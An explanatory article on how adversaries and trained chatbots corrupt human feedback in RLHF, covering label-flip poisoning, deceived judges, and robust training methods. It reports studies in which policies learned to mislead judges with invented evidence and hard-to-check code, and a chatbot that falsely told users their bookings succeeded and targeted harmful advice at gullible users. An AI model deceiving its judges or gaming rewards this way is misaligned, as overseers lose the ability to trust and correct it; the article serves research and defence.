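# Reward models trained on human judges whom adversaries are trying to fool

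## How human verdicts train a machine, and how an adversary can reach the judges

A reward model is a machine-learning model that predicts how people would judge a piece of work, most often a chatbot's answer. Companies that build chatbots use the prediction as a score and train the chatbot to write answers that score well. This technique is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). It is appealing because people only have to recognise the better of two answers, and nobody knows how to write down what makes an answer good.

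A chatbot trained on human verdicts depends on the people who give them, so anyone who wants it to behave differently can target those people instead of the software. Other systems that learn from human decisions are exposed in the same way. Email providers learn what spam is from their users, and social networks learn from their moderators. In all these settings, a judge is any person whose verdict trains or steers a system, whether a paid annotator, a user, a moderator or a fact-checker. A verdict is the judge's decision about one item, and it becomes a label once somebody records it for training.

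### From a comparison to a score

RLHF is one of several stages in making a chatbot, as Lambert explains in his textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) divides it into three steps: collecting feedback from people, fitting a reward model to that feedback, and training another model to score highly on the reward model. The standard form goes back to *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), in which Paul Christiano and colleagues replaced the numerical reward that a game or simulator normally supplies to a learning program with a person who compared two short stretches of behaviour and chose the better one.

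With a chatbot, the judge usually reads two answers to the same prompt side by side. Some companies hire annotators through specialist vendors; Lambert describes a smaller contract of about $500,000, with deliveries over six weeks. Others collect verdicts from the public, through thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons or through Arena, a website where visitors compare the answers of two models and vote. A comparison records only which answer the judge preferred, and both may be wrong.

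Suppose a judge compares two summaries of a study on a pesticide. Summary A reports the study's finding that the pesticide harms bees, and summary B leaves it out. The reward model assigns each summary a number, r(A) and r(B), and the two numbers imply a prediction about the judge:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

σ (sigma) is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. A difference of zero gives one half, a large positive difference gives almost 1, and a large negative difference gives almost 0. If r(A) is 2 and r(B) is 1, then σ(2 − 1) is about 0.73, so the model predicts that about 73 judges in 100 would choose summary A. Adding ten points to both scores doesn't change the prediction, because the formula uses only the difference between them. Statisticians call this the Bradley–Terry model.

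Fitting the reward model means adjusting its scores to make the recorded labels as probable as possible, a method called maximum likelihood. Each label carries a penalty of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the judge's choice. With the scores above, the penalty is 0.31 when a judge picks A and 1.31 when a judge picks B, so an unexpected verdict changes the scores more than an expected one. If this pair were the only data and 73 of 100 judges had chosen A, the best fit would put A ahead by ln(73/27), which is almost exactly 1. If 73 had chosen B, B would be ahead by the same amount. The calculation doesn't include the reason for a verdict, so a deceived judge counts as much as a careful one.

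The reward model also has to score answers that no judge has read, by extending the pattern it found in the labels. This matters in the last step, when the developer trains the policy, the model that is supposed to score well. The policy writes answers, the reward model scores them, and the training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from its starting point. Developers then tend to repeat the process. Lambert reports that comparisons work best when the answers come from the current family of models, and cites Meta's Llama 2, for which data collection ran to 14 stages. Judges in later rounds therefore read answers from a policy that earlier verdicts have already shaped.

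People no longer supply all of the training signal. Where a program can check the answer, as in much of mathematics, developers can build comparisons automatically, and they also use other AI models as judges. According to Lambert, outsiders do not know the mix of human and AI preferences used to train the latest models. Human verdicts matter most on questions that cannot be checked automatically, which are also the questions where it is hardest to show that a judge was wrong.

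### The same structure in a spam filter

Spam filters used this arrangement years before chatbots did. *The War Against Spam*, by the Google engineers Taylor, Fingal and Aberdeen, describes a system in which users' clicks on "Report Spam" and "Not Spam" help to set each sender's reputation score and supply training examples for filtering rules. Part of the rule-learning uses logistic regression, which passes a weighted sum of a message's features through the same function σ. The click is the verdict, and the score that determines whether a message reaches the inbox corresponds to the learned reward. Users judge one message at a time instead of comparing two, but the method is otherwise much the same.

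The larger difference is that Google doesn't train a policy to score well on its filter. Instead, spammers adapt to the filter by testing whether their messages arrive and changing them when they don't. Content moderation works similarly. Meta, which owns Facebook, uses every decision its human reviewers make to train the technology that helps it remove posts.

### True quality, the verdict and the reward

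*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three quantities that are easily confused. True quality is what the developer wants, such as a correct program. Establishing it may take several experts with no time limit, which is too expensive to do for every answer. The human verdict is what one judge decides in the few minutes available, and it stands in for true quality. The learned reward is the reward model's prediction of that verdict. It inherits the verdict's faults, so if judges overrate confident prose, the reward will tend to overrate it too.

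In the programming part of their study, Wen and colleagues counted a program as correct if it passed a full set of tests, on average 34 per problem. The judges were students who had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct. There were too few human verdicts to train a reward model, so Wen and colleagues instead rewarded programs for passing the two easiest tests. This reward had a correlation of 0.59 with the students' verdicts (1 would be perfect agreement and 0 none), nearly as high as the 0.63 between one student and another. The correlation between the students' verdicts and true correctness was only 0.49. A training reward can therefore imitate the judges well even when their verdicts are a mediocre guide to the truth.

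Lambert describes how, when a policy is trained hard against such a signal, its score usually keeps climbing while its true quality peaks and then declines. This over-optimisation differs from overfitting, where a model memorises its training examples and does badly on new ones. An over-optimised policy gets better at earning the reward on new prompts as well as old, but the reward is an imperfect measure of quality.

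### What counts as an attack on the judge

An attack on the judge is an attempt to make the recorded verdict wrong by influencing the people who judge, changing the evidence they see, or changing who gets to judge. On a question of fact, "wrong" has its ordinary meaning, but on a question of taste it can only mean a verdict other than the one the genuine judges would have given with the evidence in front of them and no interference. If the pesticide's maker gets a judge to prefer the summary that leaves out the bees, that is an attack on the judge, even though the reward model may be working correctly.

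Some inputs fool the reward model but would not fool a person. In *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) produced strings of meaningless text fragments that any reader would recognise as rubbish. A reward model that ranked first on the public test RewardBench 2 gave them an average score of 43.78, against 17.48 for answers from OpenAI's GPT-5. All 800 strings in that experiment outscored the GPT-5 answer to the same prompt. Under the preference formula, a gap of 26 points means the model predicts with near certainty that a judge would choose the gibberish. Random strings scored below zero on average, so the model favours particular patterns rather than nonsense in general.

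No judge made a mistake in that case. The labels were as good as before, and a developer who showed the strings to judges would get the right verdict on every one. Wen and colleagues likewise argue that people can reject harmful outputs once they recognise them as bad. Collecting more verdicts doesn't help after a successful attack on the judges themselves, because the same judges will repeat the error on more items of the same kind.

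Random errors also occur without an adversary, as when a tired annotator means to choose summary A and clicks on B. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026), which covers a variant of RLHF that trains the policy directly on the comparisons, distinguishes random noise caused by slips and limited expertise from labels that an adversary has flipped. It also reports that earlier work on training with a fixed set of labels had mostly addressed random noise and offered little protection against flips designed to produce a particular policy.

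Accidents can be hard to tell from attacks because honest mistakes often lean in one direction. Casper and colleagues note that annotators paid per item have a reason to cut corners, and that several annotators can make the same mistake. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that some verdicts express no preference at all, because people asked for an opinion will often make one up on the spot and give a different one when asked again. They found that this inconsistency was systematic in two collections of human feedback. Leaving out the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's verdict on whether something was harmful for 18.6% of prompts. A lopsided pattern of errors is therefore weak evidence of an adversary on its own.

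Honest disagreement among judges isn't error. In an example from *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024), annotators compared two chatbot answers about whether a gold or a silver necklace makes the better gift. One answer was 356 words long and the other 53, and the annotators differed over which they preferred. In two large sets of comparisons, the paper found that judges disagreed on 39% and 24% of the pairs. More than three-quarters of the disagreements had to do with things like length, complexity or a vague prompt. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) similarly distinguishes noise, which comes from inattention or unclear instructions, from signal, which comes from the judges' beliefs and experiences.

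When honest judges disagree about a quarter or more of all items, a split vote is almost no evidence of foul play, and a developer who discarded dissenting verdicts as suspicious would mostly discard honest ones. The reward model does not reveal the disagreement either. Models that Zhang, Wang and their co-authors trained in the usual way favoured one answer about as firmly on contested pairs as on pairs where the judges agreed.

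### Five routes to the judge

If the pesticide's maker wants chatbots to favour the summary that omits the bees, it has five ways to achieve this through the judges.

- It can persuade an honest judge, who reads both summaries and the whole study and comes away convinced that the finding about bees was too weak to mention.
- It can hide evidence. The judge never sees the part of the study about bees, and on what remains summary B really is the better one.
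- It can vote in the judge's place. Where the public does the judging, verdicts for summary B arrive from accounts that the maker controls.
- It can hire judges. Real people enter the verdicts, and they choose summary B because somebody is paying them to.
- It can flood the judges with so many disputed summaries that they give each one a few seconds, or never reach the ones that matter.

A campaign can combine these methods, but the distinctions matter for defence. Better training may help a judge resist a persuasive falsehood, but it does nothing about a page the judge never saw or a vote that no honest judge cast.

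### Who the adversary may be

The obvious adversary is an outsider with an interest in the result, such as a spammer, a company with a product to protect or a political campaign. Outsiders have more access to the judging when anyone can press a feedback button than when the judges are workers under contract.

A judge can also be the adversary. Casper and colleagues warn that a system which needs many evaluators may end up with a compromised one, although in 2023 they considered it unclear how feasible such attacks were in RLHF. In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) study the milder case of judges who misreport their preferences to pull the final policy towards what they want. A training method is strategyproof if no judge can gain by doing this, and they prove that the existing methods they examined are not. For one of these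 methods, they show that a single strategic judge can make the result almost arbitrarily bad. In their example, a judge who disagrees with all the others gains influence by overstating a preference about a feature that nobody, including that judge, cares about.

Kleine Buening and colleagues also prove that closing the loophole completely can sacrifice much of the benefit to the group. With k judges, any fully strategyproof method can, in the worst case, deliver only 1/k of the benefit that the best policy would bring, so with ten judges it may deliver a tenth. These theorems cover worst cases in a simplified mathematical setting and don't show how much damage one dishonest annotator could do to a commercial chatbot.

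The last possible adversary is the policy itself. It doesn't strictly meet the definition, because no one has to intend the deception and the policy needs no plan. Training simply reinforces whatever scored well before. If smooth argument sways the judges, the reward model learns the same weakness from their labels, the policy drifts towards smooth argument because it scores well, and the judges then approve more of its wrong answers. Wen and colleagues call this "U-Sophistry" (the U is for "unintended"). OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences*, a 2017 account of the original experiments, describes an early case in which a robot that was supposed to grasp objects learned to hold its gripper in front of the camera instead, where it blocked the view of the object and looked to the judges like a successful grasp.

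In ordinary RLHF, the policy can reach the judges only through the output they look at, so it has two of the five routes: persuading them and keeping evidence out of their view. An outsider has to pay for every attempt, whereas the policy's attempts happen during normal training, at the developer's expense. Those that succeed go into the next round of labels as examples of good work.

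## How wrong labels become wrong rewards

A reward model can tolerate many wrong labels if they fall at random, because correct labels still outnumber them on every subject. If the same number all fall on one subject, they can reverse the model's scores for that subject and leave the rest almost unchanged. Adversaries who deceive judges concentrate errors in this way, since a misleading claim about a pesticide affects verdicts about that pesticide and few others.

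### Random and targeted error

Suppose that careful judges would prefer summary A to summary B with probability p. Random label error means that every verdict has the same chance, ε (epsilon), of entering the record the wrong way round, whatever the summaries are about. The record favours A if the judge preferred A and nothing went wrong, or if the judge preferred B and the label flipped. Adding those probabilities gives:

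recorded preference for A = (1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p) = (1 − 2ε)p + ε

Subtracting one half from both sides makes the effect easier to see:

recorded preference − ½ = (1 − 2ε)(p − ½)

Random errors weaken a preference without reversing it as long as ε is below one half, because the factor (1 − 2ε) is then positive and the recorded preference stays on the same side of one half as the true one. If 73 judges in 100 prefer summary A, correct labels put its score ahead by about 1. Flipping 10% of labels at random reduces the lead to 0.77, flipping 30% reduces it to 0.37, and flipping 50% eliminates it.

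*ROPO* (2024) proves the same relationship for direct preference optimisation (DPO), a variant of RLHF without a separate reward model. The fitted preference is off by 2ε|p − ½|, so the distortion grows in proportion to the error rate and is largest where the judges agree most.

More labels can make up for random errors. *Provably Robust DPO* (Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024) proves that the error of a version of DPO that corrects for random flips is at most proportional to √(d/n) / (1 − 2ε), where n is the number of comparisons, d is the number of adjustable parameters in the policy, and ε is the fraction of labels flipped. A 4% flip rate raises this limit by a factor of 1.09, and a 30% rate raises it by a factor of 2.5. Because the limit is inversely proportional to the square root of n, a developer with 30% of labels randomly flipped needs about six times as many comparisons to get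 the same guarantee as with clean labels.

Targeted label error follows the same formula, except that ε depends on the item. In *When Human Preferences Flip*, Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025) give each comparison its own flip probability, arguing that an annotator's chance of error depends on what they are reading. If more than half the labels for one kind of item are wrong, (1 − 2ε) is negative for that kind and the recorded preference reverses, even if the average error rate is low. Collecting more labels from the same judges only makes the estimate of the reversed preference more precise.

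### A worked example

A developer collects 1,000 comparisons, of which 50 are about a pesticide that harms bees. In each of these 50, one summary reports the harm and the other leaves it out. The pesticide's maker fools the judges on 40 of them. If the other 950 labels are correct, only 4% of all the labels are wrong.

A reward model that can score this subject separately is trained on 40 verdicts for the incomplete summary and 10 for the accurate one. The best-fitting score gap is ln(40/10) = 1.39 in favour of the incomplete summary, so the model gives it an 80% chance of winning. If the same 4% error rate came from random mistakes, about 2 of these 50 labels would be wrong. The gap would then be ln(48/2) = 3.18 in favour of the accurate summary, giving it a 96% chance of winning.

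Developers usually test a reward model by measuring its held-out agreement, which is how often it matches labels from the same judges that were not used in training. Suppose a developer sets aside another 1,000 comparisons, with the same mix of subjects and the same deception, and uses them to compare the reward model trained on the deceived judges' labels with one that ranks every pair correctly. Both models match the 950 labels on other subjects. On the pesticide, the model trained on the deceived judges' labels always scores the incomplete summary higher and matches 40 of the 50 labels, while the correct model matches the other 10.

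| | Agreement with the judges, all 1,000 | Agreement with the truth, all 1,000 | Agreement with the truth, the 50 on the pesticide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deceived reward model | 99% | 95% | 0% |
| Correct reward model | 96% | 100% | 100% |

A developer who chooses a reward model by held-out agreement will therefore choose the wrong one. Training the policy can then make the damage worse. The judges picked the accurate summary one time in five, but the reward model always scores the incomplete one higher, so training pushes the policy to leave out the bees whenever someone asks about the pesticide.

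Real reward models use the same parameters for many subjects, so labels about one chemical can affect the scores for another. Correct labels about other chemicals might make the pesticide's scores more accurate, or the wrong labels about the pesticide might make the other chemicals' scores less accurate.

### Why the usual check can miss the harm

The example suggests a general argument that successful deception of judges hides itself:

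1. An adversary fools the judges on most items of some kind.
2. The reward model reproduces the judges' usual verdict on items of that kind.
3. No trusted labels exist, so the developer can test the reward model only on labels from the same judges, or from others whom the same deception would fool.
4. The test therefore rates the deceived model above a correct one, and the developer sees no sign of a problem.

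The conclusion follows from the premises by the arithmetic above, but the premise that no trusted labels exist is the easiest to dispute. A toxicologist with the complete pesticide study can determine in an afternoon which summary is accurate. Very few such labels would be enough if they covered the right subject, because the deceived model in the example would get ten out of ten trusted comparisons about the pesticide wrong. The same comparisons could also be used to test the judges.

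Knowing which subject to check is harder. If the developer draws 100 trusted comparisons at random from all subjects, about five will concern the pesticide, and the deceived model will score about 95%. Real reward models make far more ordinary mistakes than that, so five extra errors would be easy to overlook. The argument needs only the weaker and much more plausible premise that the developer has no trusted labels on the subject the adversary picked.

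### Experiments with corrupted labels

*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) measured how people, AI judges and reward models respond when someone tampers with recorded preferences. The human experiment used a method from psychology called choice blindness, in which the experimenter secretly swaps a person's choice and checks whether they notice. Fifty online workers each compared 20 pairs of chatbot answers. After four of these comparisons, the next page presented the answer they had rejected as the one they had chosen and asked them to explain why it was better.

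The participants noticed only 9% of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 participants missed all four of theirs. One participant had picked an answer that connected the name "morning star" with the planet Venus. When that answer was swapped for one that wrongly described Lucifer as a planet, the participant praised its "specific and accurate information". About a fifth of explanations drew on the swapped-in answer in this way. A third still matched the participant's original choice, and most of the rest were too vague to match either.

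The swaps suggest that asking judges to confirm or explain their recorded choices would catch few altered labels. They may have been harder to spot because the page displayed only one answer, while professional annotation software often shows both. Since the swaps came after the verdicts, they don't show that the original judgments were wrong.

Wu then tried a similar trick on fifteen language models acting as judges, using 200 pairs. After each model had made a choice and given its reasons, a calm follow-up message attributed the opposite choice to it. Nine of the models accepted the false claim at most 1.5% of the time, and the other six between 4.1% and 33% of the time. Several relied on being able to see their earlier reasoning. When the record showed only the choice, DeepSeek-R1's rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%. When the message instead described the model's choice correctly but openly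 argued that the other answer was much better, the typical model switched 91.4% of the time. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better, but replacing people with AI judges doesn't automatically remove the problem.

The experiments on reward models used about 160,000 comparisons from HH-RLHF, a public dataset from Anthropic. Wu flipped between 0% and 50% of the training labels at random and trained two models, one with 86 million parameters and one with 2 billion. In the smaller model, flipping 16.3% of the labels halved the reward margin, the average gap between the scores of the preferred and rejected answers. The larger model's margin halved when 32.6% were flipped.

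With 10% of labels flipped at random, the smaller model picked the preferred answer only 0.9 percentage points less often, and with 30% flipped, 4.5 points less often. Accuracy fell so little because it depends only on which answer has the higher score, and under the formula for random error, random flips shrink the gaps between scores without reversing them. The share of confident wrong predictions did not rise either, because the model became less confident overall. Errors targeted at one subject should instead make a model confidently wrong on that subject and leave its other scores unchanged.

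Even within this dataset, it made a large difference which labels were wrong. Wu flipped 30% of the labels, either on close pairs, where the answers' scores were nearly equal, or on clear pairs, where they were far apart. Errors on close pairs nearly destroyed the reward signal in both models, while the same number of errors on clear pairs left it largely intact. An adversary may therefore do more damage by swaying judges on difficult decisions than by getting them to accept obvious falsehoods. Judges are probably also easier to sway on close decisions, since the AI judges in the study were more likely to accept a false account of their choice when their original preference was weak.

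Wu tested whether corrupted reward models lead to worse answers by using best-of-N selection, in which a language model writes N answers to a prompt and the reward model picks the one it scores highest. The corrupted reward models chose from up to 64 answers to each of 200 prompts, and the model trained on unflipped labels graded their choices. When the unflipped model made the choices itself, the grade rose by 0.335 over a random answer. With half the labels flipped, the improvement was effectively zero. Yet every reward model, including the one trained on half-flipped labels, gave its chosen answers higher scores as N grew, so a developer watching only those scores would have seen steady progress.

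Accuracy may also understate the effect on a fully trained policy. Xu and colleagues cite an experiment by Gao, Alon and Metzler in which a 10% increase in flipped labels could cut a policy's win rate by 30%.

Wu left the test labels unflipped, so the experiment had the trusted, independent reference that a deceived developer lacks, yet overall accuracy still showed little sign of the corruption. More sensitive methods did detect the corruption. A statistical test using five training runs per condition detected every level from 10% upwards, and a comparison of single models detected 10% corruption in 64% of trials and 20% corruption in all of them. These methods need either several trained models or a reference known to be clean, and according to Wu, developers normally have neither.

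A real case that Wu also mentions supports this. UltraFeedback, a widely used collection of comparisons, contained a scoring bug, and correcting it changed the preferred answer in nearly half of the examples. Somebody found the bug only months after release, while inspecting the data by hand.

The study has important limits. The larger of the two test models tolerated about twice as much corruption as the smaller, so commercial reward models, which usually have 7 billion parameters or more, may tolerate even more. Wu estimates that perhaps 10% to 15% of the labels in HH-RLHF were already wrong before the experiment. Most importantly, the experimenter introduced the errors, either at random or according to how close the pairs were, rather than by deceiving a judge, and no condition concentrated the errors on one subject as the pesticide's maker would.

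### How many wrong labels an adversary needs

*Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) proves a minimum number of labels that an adversary must flip to impose a complete policy of its choosing in a simplified version of DPO. Each flip can shift the training signal by at most a fixed amount, so the number of flips must grow at least in proportion to how strongly the honest labels together push training away from the adversary's target. That push is summed over all the comparisons, so it generally increases with the size of the dataset.

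In *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences*, Nika, Nöther and colleagues (2025) study adversaries who add new comparisons instead, and calculate how many would always be enough for the attack to succeed. That number rises in proportion to the amount of clean data, but this doesn't show that large datasets are safe, because an adversary may need far fewer. The paper's lower limit for DPO subtracts the size of the clean dataset, so for large datasets it can fall below zero, in which case even a small attack could succeed as far as the theory shows. The theory also assumes an adversary who knows everything about the training and can construct any comparison it likes, and few real adversaries could do that.

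An adversary may need to change fewer verdicts when the system collects them during training. Yang, Lyu and colleagues prove in *Human Feedback Attack on Online RLHF* that an adversary who intercepts verdicts can steer such a system by changing a small number of them, because the system soon concentrates on the behaviour that appears best. Their defence makes the system keep exploring alternatives, but it requires a known limit on how many verdicts the adversary can change.

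An adversary who cares about only one subject has a much easier task than any of these. In the worked example, 26 wrong labels out of the 50 on the pesticide would put the incomplete summary ahead, and those 26 are only 2.6% of the 1,000 comparisons. If the developer added 99,000 honest comparisons on unrelated subjects, the same 26 labels would be 0.026% of the total but still a majority of those on the pesticide. The protection from the extra data would depend on how much the reward model applied what it had learned from other subjects to the pesticide.

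### What robust training can repair

Several methods try to make training less sensitive to wrong labels. The one proposed by Chowdhury and colleagues assumes random flips at a known rate ε. Write L for the penalty that training assigns when the recorded label is taken at face value, and L′ for the penalty if the label were reversed. The method replaces L with:

((1 − ε)L − εL′) / (1 − 2ε)

The subtraction cancels the average effect of the flips, so with enough data the training behaves as though the labels were clean. Nobody knows the flip rate ε in practice, so Chowdhury and colleagues suggest trying several values and keeping the one that does best on held-out labels (cross-validation). If the held-out labels also come from deceived judges, they have the same errors.

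The correction makes the error in the worked example larger. Only 20% of the labels on the pesticide favour the accurate summary. Given an overall error rate of 4%, the method estimates the true share as (0.20 − 0.04) / 0.92, or about 17%. The gap in favour of the incomplete summary grows from 1.39 to 1.56, because the method assumes random flips have diluted the majority view and strengthens it to compensate.

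*Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* found the same pattern on a much larger scale, using 160,000 comparisons from Reddit. The experiments flipped 30% of the labels, either at random or in a pattern chosen to steer the policy towards a particular target, and gave each method the true number of flips. They measured how far each method's policy was from one trained on clean labels.

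| Training method | No flips | Random flips | Flips chosen to steer the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 0 | 0.041 | 0.289 |
| Correction for random flips | 0 | 0.010 | 1.079 |
| Penalty for moving away from the starting policy | 0.069 | 0.087 | 0.130 |
| The same penalty, with the most influential comparisons removed | 0.069 | 0.092 | 0.118 |

The correction removed about three-quarters of the damage from random label flips, but it left the policy trained on the chosen flips almost four times as far from the clean policy as it was with no defence.

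The paper proposes removing the comparisons that could do the most harm if their labels were wrong, without trying to identify which labels are wrong. When the flips fell on exactly those comparisons, this cut the distance from 0.155 to 0.018. Against the chosen flips in the table, it removed only 42% of the wrong labels, and used alone it did slightly worse than ordinary DPO. Adding the penalty helped, but the penalty alone achieved most of the improvement, and it does some harm when there is no attack. The proposal also needs an upper limit on the number of flips, and its guarantees cover only simple policies that score each answer as a weighted sum of fixed features. The paper describes the 30% rate as a stress test. At lower rates, the distortion from the defence could exceed the damage from the attack.

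A more ambitious approach estimates which labels are likely to be wrong. Xu and colleagues' method learns a flip probability for each comparison from features such as the length of the answers, and if the probability is high enough, it trains on the opposite of the recorded label. They tested it on UltraFeedback with a small language model, flipping labels in a way that depended on the content. With 40% of labels flipped, ordinary DPO identified the better answer 52% of the time and the correction for random flips 48%, both close to chance. The new method reached 71%, close to the 73% it achieved without added flips. It also did best with two larger models, of 7 and 8 billion parameters.

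However, the test favoured the method, because the flips were simulated from the kinds of features it was designed to use, such as answer length. A deception about bees may have nothing to do with length. The proof that the method finds the right flip probabilities also assumes a model that already predicts the clean preferences accurately.

No training method can avoid this kind of assumption if it has only the labels to learn from. In the worked example, 80% of the labels favour the incomplete summary. Well-informed judges who preferred that summary 80% of the time would produce these labels, but so would judges who always preferred the accurate one, if a deception reversed 80% of their verdicts. Telling the two cases apart requires information from outside the labels, such as the finding about the bees.

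## Honest judges persuaded by convincing falsehoods

A judge can have access to a study's finding about bees and still choose the summary that omits it. The study may run to 40 pages, the judge may have three minutes, and the summary may quote the study accurately on everything else. Persuasion works on an honest judge who has the whole item and could reach the right verdict with enough time and care. It succeeds when the item passes the checks a hurried person makes, such as whether an argument is coherent and cites figures, or whether a program runs on a simple example.

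The usual measure of the damage is the false approval rate, the share of wrong outputs that judges accept as right. This rate also affects what a policy learns. Write c for the share of the policy's outputs that are right, t for the share of right outputs that judges approve, and f for the false approval rate. Then:

approval = c·t + (1 − c)·f

Suppose half the outputs are right, and judges approve 80% of the right ones and 40% of the wrong ones. Overall approval is 60%. If the policy makes its wrong outputs more convincing, so that judges approve 65% of them, overall approval rises to 72.5%. To reach 72.5% with the original approval rates, the policy would have to raise its share of right outputs from 50% to about 81%. A policy that cannot find the right answers can raise its approval only by being more convincing.

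Even a slight weakness in the judges can matter, because a reward model may exaggerate it. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) looked at 2,500 comparisons from a dataset used to train many public reward models. When only one of the two answers contained technical jargon, annotators chose it 54.4% of the time. The researchers then wrote pairs of answers that differed mainly in one feature, such as jargon or vagueness, and showed them to people and to reward models trained on the dataset. For those two features, the reward models disagreed with the human majority more than half the time. Part of this comes from the reward models themselves, since the people in the test did not share the preference. But an adversary who can shift verdicts only slightly may still have a large effect on the reward.

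The pesticide's maker could exploit the same hurried checks. However, the adversaries in the experiments below are policies that became persuasive through training and researchers who deliberately made arguments misleading. The experiments therefore give only indirect evidence of how well an outside campaign would do against professional annotators.

### Judges with three minutes and ten minutes

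Wen and colleagues measured false approval before and after RLHF on two tasks. In the first, the policy answered a question about a passage by choosing one of two options and arguing for it. The passages came from a reading test called QuALITY and were far too long to read properly in the three minutes allowed, averaging about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). The judges were 35 freelancers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, who could see the passage on screen. The second task was the ten-minute programming test described earlier, in which ten students could run each program on tests they wrote themselves.

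Both groups earned more for correct verdicts, and neither knew whether an output came from the model before or after RLHF. Wen and colleagues had dropped 10 of 45 recruits for the first task and 10 of 20 for the second, including some who agreed with any argument the model produced.

The experiment on reading questions used two reward models, one trained on people's verdicts on similar arguments and the other on public votes on Arena.

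| Task and reward | Change in approval | Judges' error rate | False approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward model for this task | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The false approval rates cover only the questions that the policy got wrong both before and after training, so the comparison is between two wrong outputs for the same question. Correctness barely changed in any of the three cases. In programming, approval and errors both rose by about 14 points, which suggests that nearly all the extra approvals went to wrong programs. With the first reward model, the judges ended up wrong 58.5% of the time on questions with two options, which is worse than random guessing.

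The readers used their full three minutes both before and after training. The students spent slightly longer on the later programs, 558 seconds against 540, and wrote slightly more tests, so carelessness doesn't explain the change. Between 71% and 90% of the judges, depending on the setup, made more errors after training, so the result didn't come from a few gullible people.

The judges' written reasons show how the policy's arguments changed with training. The policy invented evidence both before and after, but the earlier inventions were sometimes irrelevant or nonsensical, and judges found the later ones more convincing. One judge cited made-up statistics as the reason for agreeing. The policy also picked out real fragments of the passage that seemed to support a wrong answer, which could mislead even a judge who looked them up. Its arguments no longer switched from defending one option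 to defending the other.

After training, the wrong programs were harder to read, so judges relied more on running their own tests, and these programs often passed every test a judge wrote. One passed all of the judge's tests but only 26.8% of the full set, and the judge accepted it. The judge rejected the version from before training because it failed the first test, even though it passed 58.3% of the full set.

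Wen and colleagues also trained policies on true correctness instead of the imperfect reward. Correctness improved, and false approval rose much less. This suggests that the problem comes from the imperfect reward rather than from this kind of training itself.

### The dispute over the experiment

Researchers who later re-examined the code argued that the setup had made honesty almost impossible. The policy received only the opening of each story. Using OpenAI's GPT-4o as a reader, the critics estimated that this was too little to determine the right answer in about 88% of cases. The reward model received the question, the two options and the policy's argument, but none of the story. The policy therefore had almost no way to raise c in the formula above, and the reward model could not have detected an increase.

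The critics first used the original code to reproduce the original pattern, in which the reward rose while correctness slipped. They then gave both models the full story, switched from Llama 2 to Llama 3.1, and asked the policy to reason before answering. The policy's accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas the original policy's had stayed near 50%.

To see which change mattered, they kept the new model and instructions but cut the stories short again. The policy's accuracy stayed close to chance, so the missing text does explain why it couldn't learn to answer correctly. But the original pattern of rising reward and falling correctness did not return, so it must also have depended on the older model or the original instructions. Because the pattern disappears after such ordinary changes, it is a poor guide to what RLHF does in general.

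The critics retested only one of the three setups, the reading task with the general reward model, and did not repeat the study with human judges. In the programming task, they found that roughly a third of the problem descriptions were also missing their endings, and that a limit on program length might have encouraged dense code. They did not retrain the programming policy, and wrote that they would be somewhat surprised if these faults explained most of the effect in that task.

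The original researchers replied that the flawed reward models were part of the design. They argued that real judges with little time can't check a long article either, and that earlier debate experiments had also withheld the story from the judges. Nobody had instructed the policy to deceive or rewarded it for deception as such. They added that popular training software often cuts texts short, but accepted that the largest laboratories may be able to avoid this. They also accepted that people could reasonably disagree about where to draw the line between unintended and intended deception.

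The reply is right that the design imitates a judge who doesn't look anything up. But the people in the study had the passage and could search it for a quotation. The reward model could not, so the design restricted it more than the people it was meant to imitate. An appendix to the original paper lists the reward model's inputs, which don't include the story, but the paper doesn't discuss the consequences of leaving it out.

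The criticism doesn't undermine the measurements of the human judges, because those don't depend on how the policy came to write its answers. With the passage in front of them and money at stake, the judges accepted 65% of one set of wrong answers and 41% of another set for the same questions. The broader claim, that standard RLHF produces such answers by itself, is much weaker for the reading task and still open for programming. The criticism also suggests that the problem is to be expected on questions where neither the policy nor the reward model has the evidence needed to get the answer right.

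### Users who reward the wrong advice

Unlike paid annotators, users judge answers to their own questions, and they may reward a chatbot for telling them what they want to hear. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2025) trained a small, safety-trained chatbot on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models. The simulated users asked for emotional support, help with a booking, advice on a risky decision, or a view on politics.

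In each setting, the chatbot learned harmful behaviour within a few rounds of training. It encouraged users who wanted to return to drugs and played down the risks of skipping essential medicine. When the booking system failed, it told users that their booking had gone through, and they had no way to check.

The researchers then made only 2% of the users in the emotional-support setting susceptible, meaning that these users rewarded the chatbot for encouraging harmful behaviour. The chatbot could read notes about each user's character, and it learned to give harmful advice to the susceptible users and sensible advice to the rest. In one test, two users sent the same message about losing their temper at work and at home. The chatbot suggested that the user described as independent look for the causes of his anger, but told the one described as gullible that his wife and staff were to blame.

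Here the errors are targeted at certain people instead of certain subjects, and averages hide them in the same way. After training with users of whom 2% were susceptible, the chatbot scored the same as before on standard tests for flattery and toxic language.

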